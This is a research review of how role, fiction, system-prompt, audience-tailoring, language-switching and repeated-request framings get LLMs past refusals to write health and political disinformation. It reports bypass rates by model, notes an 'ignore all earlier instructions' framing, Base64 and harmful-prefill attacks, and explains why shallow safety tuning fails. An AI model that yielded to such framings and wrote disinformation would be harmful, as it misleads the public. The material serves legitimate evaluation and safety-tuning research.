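In a repeat of the test 12 weeks later, in December 2023, Copilot now wrote the sunscreen and diet posts on a plain request. ChatGPT, which had done so in the first test, now wrote them only when the prompt included a role or a story. Claude 2 still refused.

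The researchers also added new topics, and the same framing worked on only some of them. Gemini Pro, which had replaced PaLM 2 in Bard, wrote misleading text about sunscreen and the alkaline diet without any framing. Even with a framing, it refused to claim that vaccines cause autism or that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Llama 2 also refused the vaccine claim throughout, but it wrote the hydroxychloroquine post when given a framing.

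*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) moved the framing into the system prompt. It tested five models from 2024 through their APIs, with a system prompt that told each model to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone. The researchers asked each model ten health questions, twice each. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20, for a total of 88 out of 100. The false answers included claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

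In this setup, the user asks an honest question and the developer's system prompt tells the model to lie, so the user's message contains nothing for the model to refuse. The system prompt assigned a role but also directly ordered wrong answers, so the result is stronger evidence about the authority of system prompts than about roles. To separate the two, researchers would have to put the same order in a user's message.

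The GPT Store, where OpenAI's customers publish customized versions of ChatGPT, accepted similar instructions. RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*, a trade-press report on the study, gives a disinformation rate of 97 percent for GPTs that were already public there. The researchers had searched for GPTs that seemed to answer with disinformation, so the rate doesn't describe the store as a whole.

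### The November 2025 test

For their 2026 study of consumer apps, Modi and colleagues took 90 prompts from the 2023 tests, covering six topics: sunscreen, alkaline diets, vaccines and autism, hydroxychloroquine, sugar as a cause of cancer, and genetically modified food as a means of population control. One researcher entered each prompt in a new session, and two coded the replies independently and never disagreed.

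The table shows how many of the 30 replies to each kind of prompt contained disinformation. The last two columns give the lowest bypass rate consistent with these counts, assuming every framed prompt has a direct counterpart. Corrections and clear disclaimers count as refusals here.

| App and model | Direct | Character | Fiction | Lowest bypass rate, character | Lowest bypass rate, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
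| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) | 28 (93%) | 100% | 93% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 (47%) | 28 (93%) | 24 (80%) | 88% | 63% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 (47%) | 21 (70%) | 25 (83%) | 44% | 69% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 (63%) | 10 (33%) | 25 (83%) | 0% | 55% |

Gemini matched ChatGPT and Claude on direct requests but did worst of the six on framed ones. Modi and colleagues conclude that its protection depends mainly on a request's phrasing rather than its substance, which seems right for these topics.

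The 2026 study's comparison with 2023 is less reliable. The study describes ChatGPT as improved because it wrote disinformation in response to plain requests in 2023 but not in 2025. But 37 of ChatGPT's 40 posts in September 2023 carried a disclaimer, either that the content was fictional or that readers should check with a doctor. Menz and colleagues still counted those posts because the disclaimers came after the references and were easy to delete. The 2026 study does not count replies with a clear disclaimer that their content is inaccurate, so under its rule ChatGPT's score for September 2023 could have been as low as 3 out of 40.

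The 2026 study also describes Copilot as having become worse since 2023, when it rejected every direct request. Copilot did reject them all in September 2023, but it was already complying by December.

The zeros for ChatGPT and Claude are hard to reconcile with Kaneko and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet complied with about three-quarters of framed requests for false news. The models in the health test were slightly newer, and the apps have their own protections. It probably also matters that all six health claims are well-known hoaxes, while the details in the false news were newly invented. Copilot failed 60 times out of 90 with a model from the same GPT-5 family as ChatGPT's, which suggests that the model version and the layers a company adds around the model can also change the result greatly.

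### What a score of zero can establish

A zero in a small sample does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a model produces disinformation for a share *p* of such requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at the usual level of confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

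For 30 requests the limit is 9.5 percent, and for 90 it is 3.3 percent. A model that wrote disinformation for one in every eleven fiction requests could therefore have scored zero out of 30. The 3.3 percent limit applies to the average across direct, character and fiction prompts, and a model can do much worse on one kind than on another, as Gemini did.

The requests were not independent, though, because they shared six topics. If a model has learned to reject the claim about vaccines and autism, it will probably reject it in every wording, and the fifth prompt on that topic adds little information to the first four. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

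effective *n* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts on each topic, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two prompts on the same topic. *ρ* is 0 if the topic makes no difference and 1 if all the prompts on a topic succeed or fail together. If the prompts were evenly divided among topics, each topic had 5 of the 30 prompts of one kind and 15 of all 90. The highest rates consistent with a score of zero are then roughly as follows.

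| Correlation within a topic | 0 out of 30 | 0 out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 23% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |

At a correlation of 0.5, tripling the number of prompts lowers the limit by only three points. With perfect correlation, the test is equivalent to six observations. The true correlation for ChatGPT and Claude is unknown because neither model failed, which leaves no failures to estimate it from. But results for Gemini Pro and Llama 2 varied sharply between topics in December 2023, so it isn't safe to assume the correlation is zero. Adding topics would tighten the limits much faster than adding wordings.

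Kanke handled the same problem better in *DeflectBench*, which calculates margins of error by repeatedly resampling its 80 claims, keeping all the replies about each claim together. The margins therefore widen when a model's results for the same claim are alike. However, this method would still have given a result of zero a margin of zero, because resampling zeros produces only zeros.

The limits also apply only to prompts like those tested. The 2025 test reused the 2023 framings, and Menz and colleagues had published their prompts in a supplement to the 2024 article. Developers could have trained their models against those prompts, directly or through later test sets. A score of zero on prompts that have been public for over a year is therefore weaker evidence about how a model would respond to a new framing.

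### Roles that make refusals more likely

Grok 4 failed on 19 direct prompts but only 10 character prompts. If all 60 results were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 100 (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Because the prompts shared six topics, the evidence is weaker than that, but it still counts against the assumption that a framing can only increase failures. Modi and colleagues call Grok's pattern mixed, although they also write that its rates increased under the framings. The two framings together produced 35 failures out of 60, or 58 percent, slightly below the 63 percent for direct prompts.

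The counts alone don't explain why the character prompts did worse. Perhaps the order not to decline made the request look more suspicious, or perhaps Grok, when asked to be a doctor, wrote more like one and corrected the claim. The study counts refusals and corrections the same way, so the only way to find out would be to read the replies. Heppell and colleagues had already noted, citing earlier research, that a role can strengthen a model's safeguards or affect them unpredictably.

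*DeflectBench*, the test of deflecting attention from a claim, provides a clearer case, with newer models and many more replies. In the August 2026 results, Kanke compared a plain request with one that cast the model as a debate coach preparing examples for students and one in which the user claimed to be running a political campaign. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Plain request | Debate coach | Political campaign |
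|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6 | 0.6 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

How the text would be used explains the difference better than the respectability of the role alone. Running a campaign is as legal and ordinary as coaching a debate team, but the campaign would use the trick on voters, while the coach's students would study examples of it to learn to recognize it. The fact-checker in Heppell and colleagues' prompts fits this explanation, and so does the marketer in the Sydney simulation, who was supposedly working on general strategy. The news curator of 2023 fits it less well, since curators choose what the public reads.

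The coach role worked even for personal attacks, and it also changed what the models wrote. Depending on the model, between 89.2 and 99.1 percent of the replies named the trick alongside the example, so Kanke describes the result as labeled compliance rather than a clean bypass. The label would be useful to a student and suggests that the models were producing teaching material, as the prompt had asked, although a propagandist could delete it.

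As Kanke points out, these framings changed several things at once, including the role, the stated intent and the format of the reply. Establishing which of them mattered would take further tests. Prompts that mentioned a campaign but did not name or define the trick offer a small hint. GPT-5.5 refused 90.8 percent of those, compared with 2.0 percent when a similar prompt left out the campaign, so for this model the stated purpose was enough to cause most of the refusals.

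### Asking again after a refusal

In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) imitated a user who reframes a request after a refusal, using up to four rounds. They began with a plain request for a statement supporting a misleading medical claim. If the model declined, they told it that the text was for fiction, and if it declined again, they asked it to play a doctor who blogs. In the last round, they repeated the doctor prompt in a new conversation, in case the earlier refusals had influenced the model. They tested seven systems, which were DeepSeek-V3 and R1, three OpenAI models in ChatGPT, and two versions of GPT-4o in Copilot. These systems are now old, because the tests ran from 27 February to 12 March 2025, although the article appeared in November 2026.

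There were 50 attempts per system, 350 in all. The plain request succeeded in 126 cases (36 percent), and a later round succeeded in another 174 (50 percent). The remaining 50 (14 percent) never succeeded. The researchers reframed exactly the requests that had failed, so the bypass rate here can be calculated directly as 174 ÷ 224, or 78 percent.

| System | Plain request succeeded | Later round succeeded | Never succeeded | Bypass rate |
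|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 37 | 1 | 97% |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, in Copilot | 19 | 16 | 15 | 52% |

Copilot's reasoning version was the most resistant of the seven systems, although it still refused only 15 of 50 requests to the end. On plain requests alone, it did worse than either DeepSeek model, so a test without framings would have ranked these three in nearly the reverse order.

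Yang and colleagues chose one misleading claim for each of 14 medical specialties and used it for every patient record from that specialty, so the 50 attempts tested only 14 claims, three or five times each. The 15 refusals could have come from as few as three claims. The researchers also deliberately included a few claims without a definite answer, such as that coffee is bad for the heart, and a model that argues for one of these has not necessarily failed.

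The study can't show which framing worked better, because it tried the doctor prompt only on requests that had failed with fiction, in conversations that already contained two refusals. Fiction, which came first, accounted for every success with a framing on both DeepSeek models and for 15 of 16 on Copilot's reasoning version. The study also had no group that received the plain request again. Chat models vary their replies, so some of the 174 later successes, possibly including the one in a fresh conversation, might have come from repeating the request.

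Yang and colleagues found that Copilot was better protected than ChatGPT, whichever GPT model was running, and they attribute this to additional safeguards in Copilot. Menz and colleagues had also found Copilot better protected in September 2023, but they found ChatGPT better protected in December 2023. By November 2025 ChatGPT was ahead again, with no failures, compared with 60 out of 90 for Copilot. The topics and scoring differed between some of these tests, but the ranking of the two apps changed three times in about two years, and both ran OpenAI's models throughout.

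## Does naming an audience or changing the language weaken refusals?

Businesses often adapt texts for particular readers, such as by writing separate leaflets for pensioners and students or replacing an American example with a Brazilian one in a translation. A request for a false vaccine story aimed at retired conservatives contains the same falsehood as a request for the story alone, but many of its words concern tone, local detail and the reader's interests. If models refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples in their safety tuning, the extra words could make refusal less likely by weakening that resemblance.

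Naming an audience could also make a request look worse, since choosing whom to mislead is part of running an influence campaign. In *DeflectBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused more often when the user mentioned a political campaign.

### The first measurements

In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) reported the first evidence that tailoring articles to an audience lowers refusals. In the second half of 2024, they asked six models for English news articles supporting six false narratives about health and politics. Some requests mentioned no audience, some named one of seven broad groups (such as students, rural residents or European conservatives), and some also described the group in detail.

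The paper reports refusals in 5.2 percent of cases without an audience, 4.5 percent with a named group and 3.5 percent with a described one. These figures are probably too low. They add up to about 13 percent, which is also the average of the refusal rates the paper gives for each model, so they look like shares of all 2,268 articles rather than of the 756 in each condition. If so, the true rates are three times as high, about 15.6, 13.5 and 10.5 percent. Either way, describing the audience reduced refusals by about a third.

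About four-fifths of the refusals came from one model, Gemma 2 27B. GPT-4o, Mistral Nemo and Vicuna refused 1 percent of requests or fewer, so naming an audience could hardly make them more compliant. The baseline is also narrow, since each model's 126 replies without an audience answered the same six requests. This is because a prompt that names no group is identical for all seven groups.

Zugecova and colleagues warn that something else, such as prompt length, might explain the decrease. This is plausible because Kaneko and colleagues included unrelated news among the five framings that, on average, raised compliance in their tests. A fairer test would compare a description of the reader with an equally long, irrelevant passage.

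### Eight models and 150 reader profiles

Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They took 432 requests that earlier researchers had built around 324 false narratives. Some requests openly asked for fake news, and others only for a news article. They sent each request without an audience and then with each of 150 reader profiles, which combined six countries, five generations and five political leanings. The country determined the language: English for the United States and the United Kingdom, Russian for Russia and Ukraine, Portuguese for Brazil and Hindi for India.

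Each of the eight models answered every prompt three times, producing a collection of 1,596,672 texts called AI-TRAITS. The added instruction named a reader and also asked for specific national and cultural references. Some reader profiles are implausible because the researchers combined every generation with every political leaning. Thirty of them describe children aged 12 or under, including far-left and far-right ones.

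The table gives compliance rates for the models, all available by December 2024. A reply counts as compliance only if the article contains no warning, and the rates exclude malformed replies. The last column gives the lowest bypass rate consistent with the figures, counting warnings as refusals.

| Model | No profile | Reader profile | Lowest bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 39% |
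| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% | 40% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.6% | 96.0% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.6% | 93.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% | 2% |
| All | 78.2% | 82.2% | 18% |

Adding a reader profile raised compliance by four points, but the models already complied with almost four in five requests without one. That high baseline matters far more than the profile's effect. The abstract describes the increase as affecting all the models, but Llama's compliance fell slightly.

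Among models with safeguards, the profile's effect varied. Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same compliance rate without a profile, but adding one raised Gemma's by ten points and Claude's by less than one. Mistral Nemo refused or added a warning about one time in eight without a profile, and only one time in 25 with one.

Leite and colleagues say their four-point increase is larger than the 1.7-point increase in the 2024 study. But if the 2024 percentages use the wrong denominator, the earlier increase was about five points, and their larger study found a slightly smaller effect.

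Leaving out malformed replies also makes some of the models look more useful for propaganda than they are. When the prompt included a profile, 30.1 percent of Vicuna's replies and 24.9 percent of Qwen's broke off or came in the wrong language. Qwen's compliance rate falls from 93.8 to 70.4 percent when those replies are counted.

### How well the models tailored the text

Leite and colleagues measured tailoring by having a judge model decide whether each text reflected the reader's country, generation and politics. Averaged over the three traits, the success rate was 91.3 percent for Grok-2, 85.4 percent for GPT-4o and 71.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five open-weight models ranged from 41.0 percent for Vicuna to 60.6 percent for Qwen. These scores are rough, since human annotators often disagreed about whether a text was tailored.

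Country was the easiest trait to reflect and generation was usually the hardest. Claude reflected country in 88.0 percent of cases and generation in 51.9 percent. The paper states that Grok-2 and GPT-4o matched all three traits at once in over 80 percent of cases, but this cannot be right for GPT-4o because it matched the reader's politics in only 78.5 percent.

English texts for older readers contained more words about memory and the past, while those for the youngest readers contained more internet slang. Across all four languages, tailored texts used an average of 4.28 persuasion techniques, compared with 3.01 in untailored texts. However, this comparison included all the untailored texts but only the tailored texts that the judge considered successful. Grok-2 and GPT-4o wrote a disproportionate share of those tailored texts, so part of the difference may reflect how these two models write.

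The whole of GPT-4o's contribution, almost 200,000 texts, cost about $540.

### Topics and names that led to refusals

Stories about religion, health and crime drew the most refusals in AI-TRAITS, and stories about justice and the economy drew the fewest. Leite and colleagues also rank names by the models' refusal rate on requests that mention them. Zelensky, Adolf Hitler and Nazism rank highest, and the researchers conclude that politically charged names trigger refusals.

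The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. All three names have exactly the same refusal rate, 54.80 percent, and Bernie Sanders shares a rate of 46.55 percent with two other people on the list. Each group of names probably comes from the same one or two narratives. The models may have been reacting to those narratives rather than to the names, so the list does not show how they would treat a different narrative about Zelensky.

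### Test requests from local fact-checks

AI-TRAITS adapts the same stories to every country, but real disinformation usually comes from local conflicts. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,815 fact-checks published in the United States and India between 2022 and 2024. The researchers grouped related false claims into 501 narratives and used a language model to turn each narrative into a request for a social media post. People who knew the language and the country reviewed the requests.

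The table shows the percentage of requests that a judge model rated as successful. The GPT versions date from July and August 2024, and the paper appeared in September 2025.

| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6 | 55.4 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4 | 17.6 | 36.1 | 39.3 |

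GPT-4o both wrote and answered the requests. Cuevas and colleagues point out that this could inflate its score, because the requests had already passed its safeguards. The results changed little when Llama wrote the requests instead.

Both Llama models resisted Spanish requests better than English ones. The 27-point gap for the 70B model is too large to be chance, and both models also resisted Spanish requests better in two other versions of the test. But the Spanish requests came from different fact-checkers and covered different stories. Llama may have been better prepared for those stories, since refusals in this study clustered around particular topics. In the United States, the models most often refused claims about public health, and they also refused some about foreign wars and public figures. In India, they mainly refused claims about religious and ethnic conflict and prominent politicians.

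The two sets of English requests had similar success rates even though their stories came from different countries. In one version, Hindi requests succeeded somewhat more often than English ones about India on all four models, but in the other two versions this reversed on the Llama models. In a further experiment, the researchers reworded the requests slightly and asked for a news headline. Llama 3.1 8B complied with more than 70 percent of the Hindi requests, a far higher share than in the other languages.

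### The same claim in different languages

To isolate the effect of language, Khan and colleagues kept the claims the same and translated 440 requests by hand into eight languages. Native speakers read the replies. Overall, the models complied least often in English. Llama 3.3 70B wrote almost every article requested in Nepali, and GPT-4o often wrote every one requested in Urdu. For claims from Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77 percent of requests in English, 93 percent in French and 100 percent in Urdu.

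Igbo, a Nigerian language with very little text online, was an exception. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in most of the other languages, and Khan and colleagues suggest that it may refuse more when it understands a request poorly. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, one Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of harmless requests in Punjabi, which fits this explanation. Such a high refusal rate gives readers some protection, but only because the model is of little use in their language.

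The filter Llama Guard 3 8B shows the opposite pattern in Igbo, flagging only 9.1 percent of requests as unsafe, compared with 42.6 percent in English. It flagged more in Urdu (50.3 percent) than in English, so it is not weaker in every language with less training data.

Other tests also found fewer refusals outside English, but some of the results are hard to interpret because the models' replies were poorly written. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open-weight models refused misinformation requests less often in Somali than in English, by an average of 53 points. According to the paper, not every reply that isn't a refusal should be counted as harmful, because some of the Somali text made little sense.

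*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) reports refusal messages in 19 percent of English texts, 11 percent of German ones and 5 to 13 percent of those in eight other European languages. Half of the requests asked for arguments against the false narrative, so these rates cover rebuttals as well as disinformation. Outside English and German, about a third of the texts contained garbled or irrelevant material, compared with 2 percent in English. A propagandist working in Slovak or Estonian would therefore meet fewer refusals than in English but have to discard more of the output.

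Government AI safety institutes found smaller gaps when they jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safety in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in some other languages. The test did not include misinformation.

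Poor comprehension cannot explain the whole gap in refusals between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined the internal activations of models that refused fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data. In most of the 23 languages, the activations still separated harmful from harmless requests well.

Safety tuning done mostly in English is a more likely cause. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tuned models to refuse and found that English examples alone did not make them reliably safe in other European languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Examples in several languages worked better and did not reduce general performance.

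### Are people who use other languages less protected?

Switching to a language with little training data probably weakens refusals. Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they changed the language and kept the claim the same. The other two large studies seem to disagree mainly because they measured something else. Cuevas and colleagues changed the stories along with the language. Leite and colleagues kept the requests in English and changed only the language of the requested article.

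With that method, language made little difference. Without a reader profile, compliance was 75.6 percent for English articles, 76.5 for Russian, 80.3 for Hindi and 80.7 for Portuguese. With a profile, compliance for English rose to 83.5 percent, compared with 80.4 for both Russian and Hindi.

Even these small differences are uncertain. Leite and colleagues noticed that refusals and warnings mostly appeared in English, whatever language the article was meant to be in. They discarded replies in the wrong language as malformed before counting refusals. If this removed English refusals to write Hindi articles, the reported compliance rate for Hindi is too high.

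The study also reports that Russian drew the most refusals from every model except Mistral. This may be partly because AI-TRAITS contains twice as many Russian texts as Hindi or Portuguese ones. Using Russian does not reliably protect against disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian, and the Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the prompts were in Russian.

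This evidence comes mainly from models released in 2024 and 2025. Quelle and colleagues tested newer models but only in English, and they expect compliance to be higher in other languages. Newer models sometimes refuse less. In Macko's results, refusal messages fell from 32 percent of texts for Llama 3.1 70B to 1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 21 percent for Gemma 2 27B to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, although Gemma 3 often added a disclaimer.

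It is also unclear whether reader profiles still have an effect. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models harmless tasks with demographic personas and found that the personas affected refusals less in more capable models. But *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that some recent models still refuse political questions at different rates depending on a short biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of such questions and GPT-6 Luna 2.4 percent. Neither study described the intended reader of a false article, so both give only indirect evidence about tailored disinformation.

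Someone who wants to mislead Nepali readers can write the request in Nepali, ask in English for a Nepali article, or have an English article translated. If any of these routes works, refusals on the others don't protect those readers, and requests in English often worked. Llama 3.3 70B was most cautious about American claims in English, yet it still wrote 68 percent of those articles.

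## Why does safety tuning give way to a reworded request?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why a model refuses a request in one wording and fulfills it in another. Safety training may have conflicting aims and cover too few kinds of wording. It may mostly affect the first words of a reply. It may not stop the model from writing a falsehood that it can detect. Or the request may lack the information that would justify a refusal. Most of the supporting experiments used requests for help with crimes and other overt harms, so the explanations need to be checked separately against the evidence on misleading text.

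### Competing aims and gaps in coverage

The best-known account, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), describes two ways for safety tuning to fail. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt sets the model's training aims against each other. The model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but the prompt is written so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an improbable sequence of words. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than the refusal examples do, so a model can understand a request that resembles nothing it learned to refuse.

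They tested both ideas in 2023 on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3 percent of the plain requests. The rate was 25 percent when the prompt also ruled out the usual refusal phrases, and zero when it encouraged them. Telling the model to open with enthusiastic agreement produced harmful answers to 22 percent of the requests, compared with 6 percent for a neutral greeting. That difference, seven requests against two, could be due to chance.

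Safety training can fail on kinds of requests that it didn't cover but the model can still understand. "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls this mismatched generalization and tests it with requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 percent of these requests and Claude v1.3 to 38 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3 percent, mostly because it could not read them. The paper also gives an example involving misleading text, in which a user asks for an article in the style of a particular fake news site. That site's articles were probably in the model's pretraining data but not in its refusal examples.

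Gaps in the coverage of safety training could explain several findings on misleading text. Models refuse less in languages with little training data, and GPT-5 refused far more false news requests when the prompt called the task fake news. Competing objectives could explain why the framing that worked best on GPT-5 was an order to ignore all earlier instructions. But many results fit either explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists a claimed research purpose under competing objectives because it strengthens the pull toward being helpful, but the claim could equally work because few refusal examples mention research. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both explanations as hypotheses and calls the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood".

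The two explanations lead to different predictions about remedies. If the problem is coverage, adding examples of the missing wording should fix it with little loss in performance, whereas if the aims compete, more refusals should mean fewer useful answers. For languages, the evidence favors the coverage explanation, since tuning models on refusals in several European languages made them safer without reducing their general performance.

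Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused every role-play request in the 2023 test, including a kind that worked on GPT-4 75 percent of the time. It also refused a harmless request inside the same role play. Claude 2 later behaved similarly in the health tests, sometimes declining to play any character. But the training did not protect Claude v1.3 against other wordings. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other method worked.

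The range of wordings in safety-tuning data seems to matter more than the range of topics. The data contains many more examples of toxic requests than of requests for false news, yet models refuse toxic requests only slightly more often.

Some of the conflict between aims is already in the training data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had a judge model check HH-RLHF, a popular collection of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred. Of the rejected replies, 87.2 percent were safe, because people often chose replies for their helpfulness. In one pair, they preferred a reply that offered to help find a senator's home address over one that refused to give it out. Most of the preferred replies were safe too, so a model learns nothing about refusing from the typical pair, but pairs like the senator's train it to help when it should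 refuse.

Wei and his coauthors also argued that larger models would not solve either problem, and might make the second one worse because they understand more kinds of wording. In a small experiment with three sizes of Qwen3, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary preference training left the larger models less safe. Results on misleading text conflict. In Kaneko and colleagues' false news tests, the larger model in each open-weight family complied slightly less often with framed requests, but in the tests built from local fact-checks, Llama 3.1 70B complied far more often than the 8B version.

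### Tuning that changes only the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the place in a reply where tuning has its effect. They compared a tuned model with the base model it came from, one token at a time. At position *k*, each model assigns a probability to every token *v* that could come next, given the prompt *x* and the earlier tokens of the reply, *y*₍<*k*₎. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

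D_KL(tuned ‖ base) at *k* = Σᵥ p_tuned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<*k*₎) × log [ p_tuned(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<*k*₎) ÷ p_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<*k*₎) ]

The divergence is zero if the two models make the same predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the tuned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65. If two tokens are also possible at a later position, and the tuned model gives one of them a probability of 0.60 while the base model gives it 0.55, the divergence there is about 0.005.

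The researchers measured this on harmful answers to 330 requests, using Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In both, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The implication follows from how a model assigns a probability to a whole reply, *h*:

p(*h* | *x*) = p(first token | *x*) × p(all later tokens | *x*, first token)

Tuning can make a harmful reply very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its opening words. Given those words, the rest of the reply may be almost as likely as in the base model, so if something gets the model past the opening, the rest of the harmful answer tends to follow.

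Two further tests support this. In the first, the researchers started the replies of base models, which have no safety tuning, with a few words of refusal. Depending on the words, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for Gemma. In the second, they started the safety-tuned Llama's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and the model went on to give harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time.

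Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers for the model do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

To remedy this, they supplied those missing examples by training Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer were followed abruptly by a refusal. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also trained models to refuse after an unsafe answer has begun. In May 2026, Kumar and his coauthors instead sorted the training pairs from easy to hard for the particular model and introduced the hard ones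 gradually.

The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful. For the tests in *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), it shows the percentage that contained no refusal.

| Study and model | What the testers did | Ordinary tuning | Deeper tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2024, Llama 2 7B | Started the reply with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024, Llama 2 7B | Added a computer-optimized string to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
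| Zhang and colleagues, October 2025, Gemma 2 9B | Started the reply with 500 harmful tokens | 98.7–100 | 38.7–53.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2025, Gemma 2 9B | Had a program paraphrase the request | 92 | 94 |
| Kumar and colleagues, May 2026, Qwen3 8B | Started the reply with 20 harmful tokens | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues, May 2026, average of three models | Used five kinds of attack | 37.4 | 20.9 |

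Deeper tuning clearly helps when the tester controls the start of the reply, although the protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Newer models have the weakness too. In the 2025 tests, the refusal rate of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss fell from almost 100 percent to below 10 percent when the reply began with 25 harmful tokens. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers describe as deeply tuned, fell below 25 percent after 100 tokens.

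The May 2026 results also show how far into a reply the change extends. Ordinary preference training lowered the log probability of each token by an average of 3.3 over positions 20 to 100 of a harmful reply, and the new method lowered it by 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, the typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and about 8,000 times less likely with the new method.

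Of the tests in the table, paraphrasing most resembles a role or a story, so its result matters most for misleading text. Deeper tuning made no meaningful difference to Gemma 2 on this test (a gap of two points is one request out of 50). Kumar and his coauthors likewise got their smallest improvement on Llama 3 8B when another model repeatedly rewrote the request, and that improvement was within the normal variation between training runs.

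A role or a story changes the context from which the model predicts the opening words of its reply, but doesn't dictate those words. Shallow tuning can explain why a model that has started a false article usually finishes it, but not why the role of a debate coach gets it to start and the role of a campaigner does not. The 2023 health prompts combined a role or a story with orders not to decline, and those orders come closer to acting on the opening words.

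In some chat models, safety tuning also affects the response well past the first words. Most of ChatGPT's health posts in September 2023 ended with a disclaimer, and GPT-5.6 Sol often removed the harmful part of a propaganda claim while writing the post. A model whose tuning affected only its first few tokens would be unlikely to do either.

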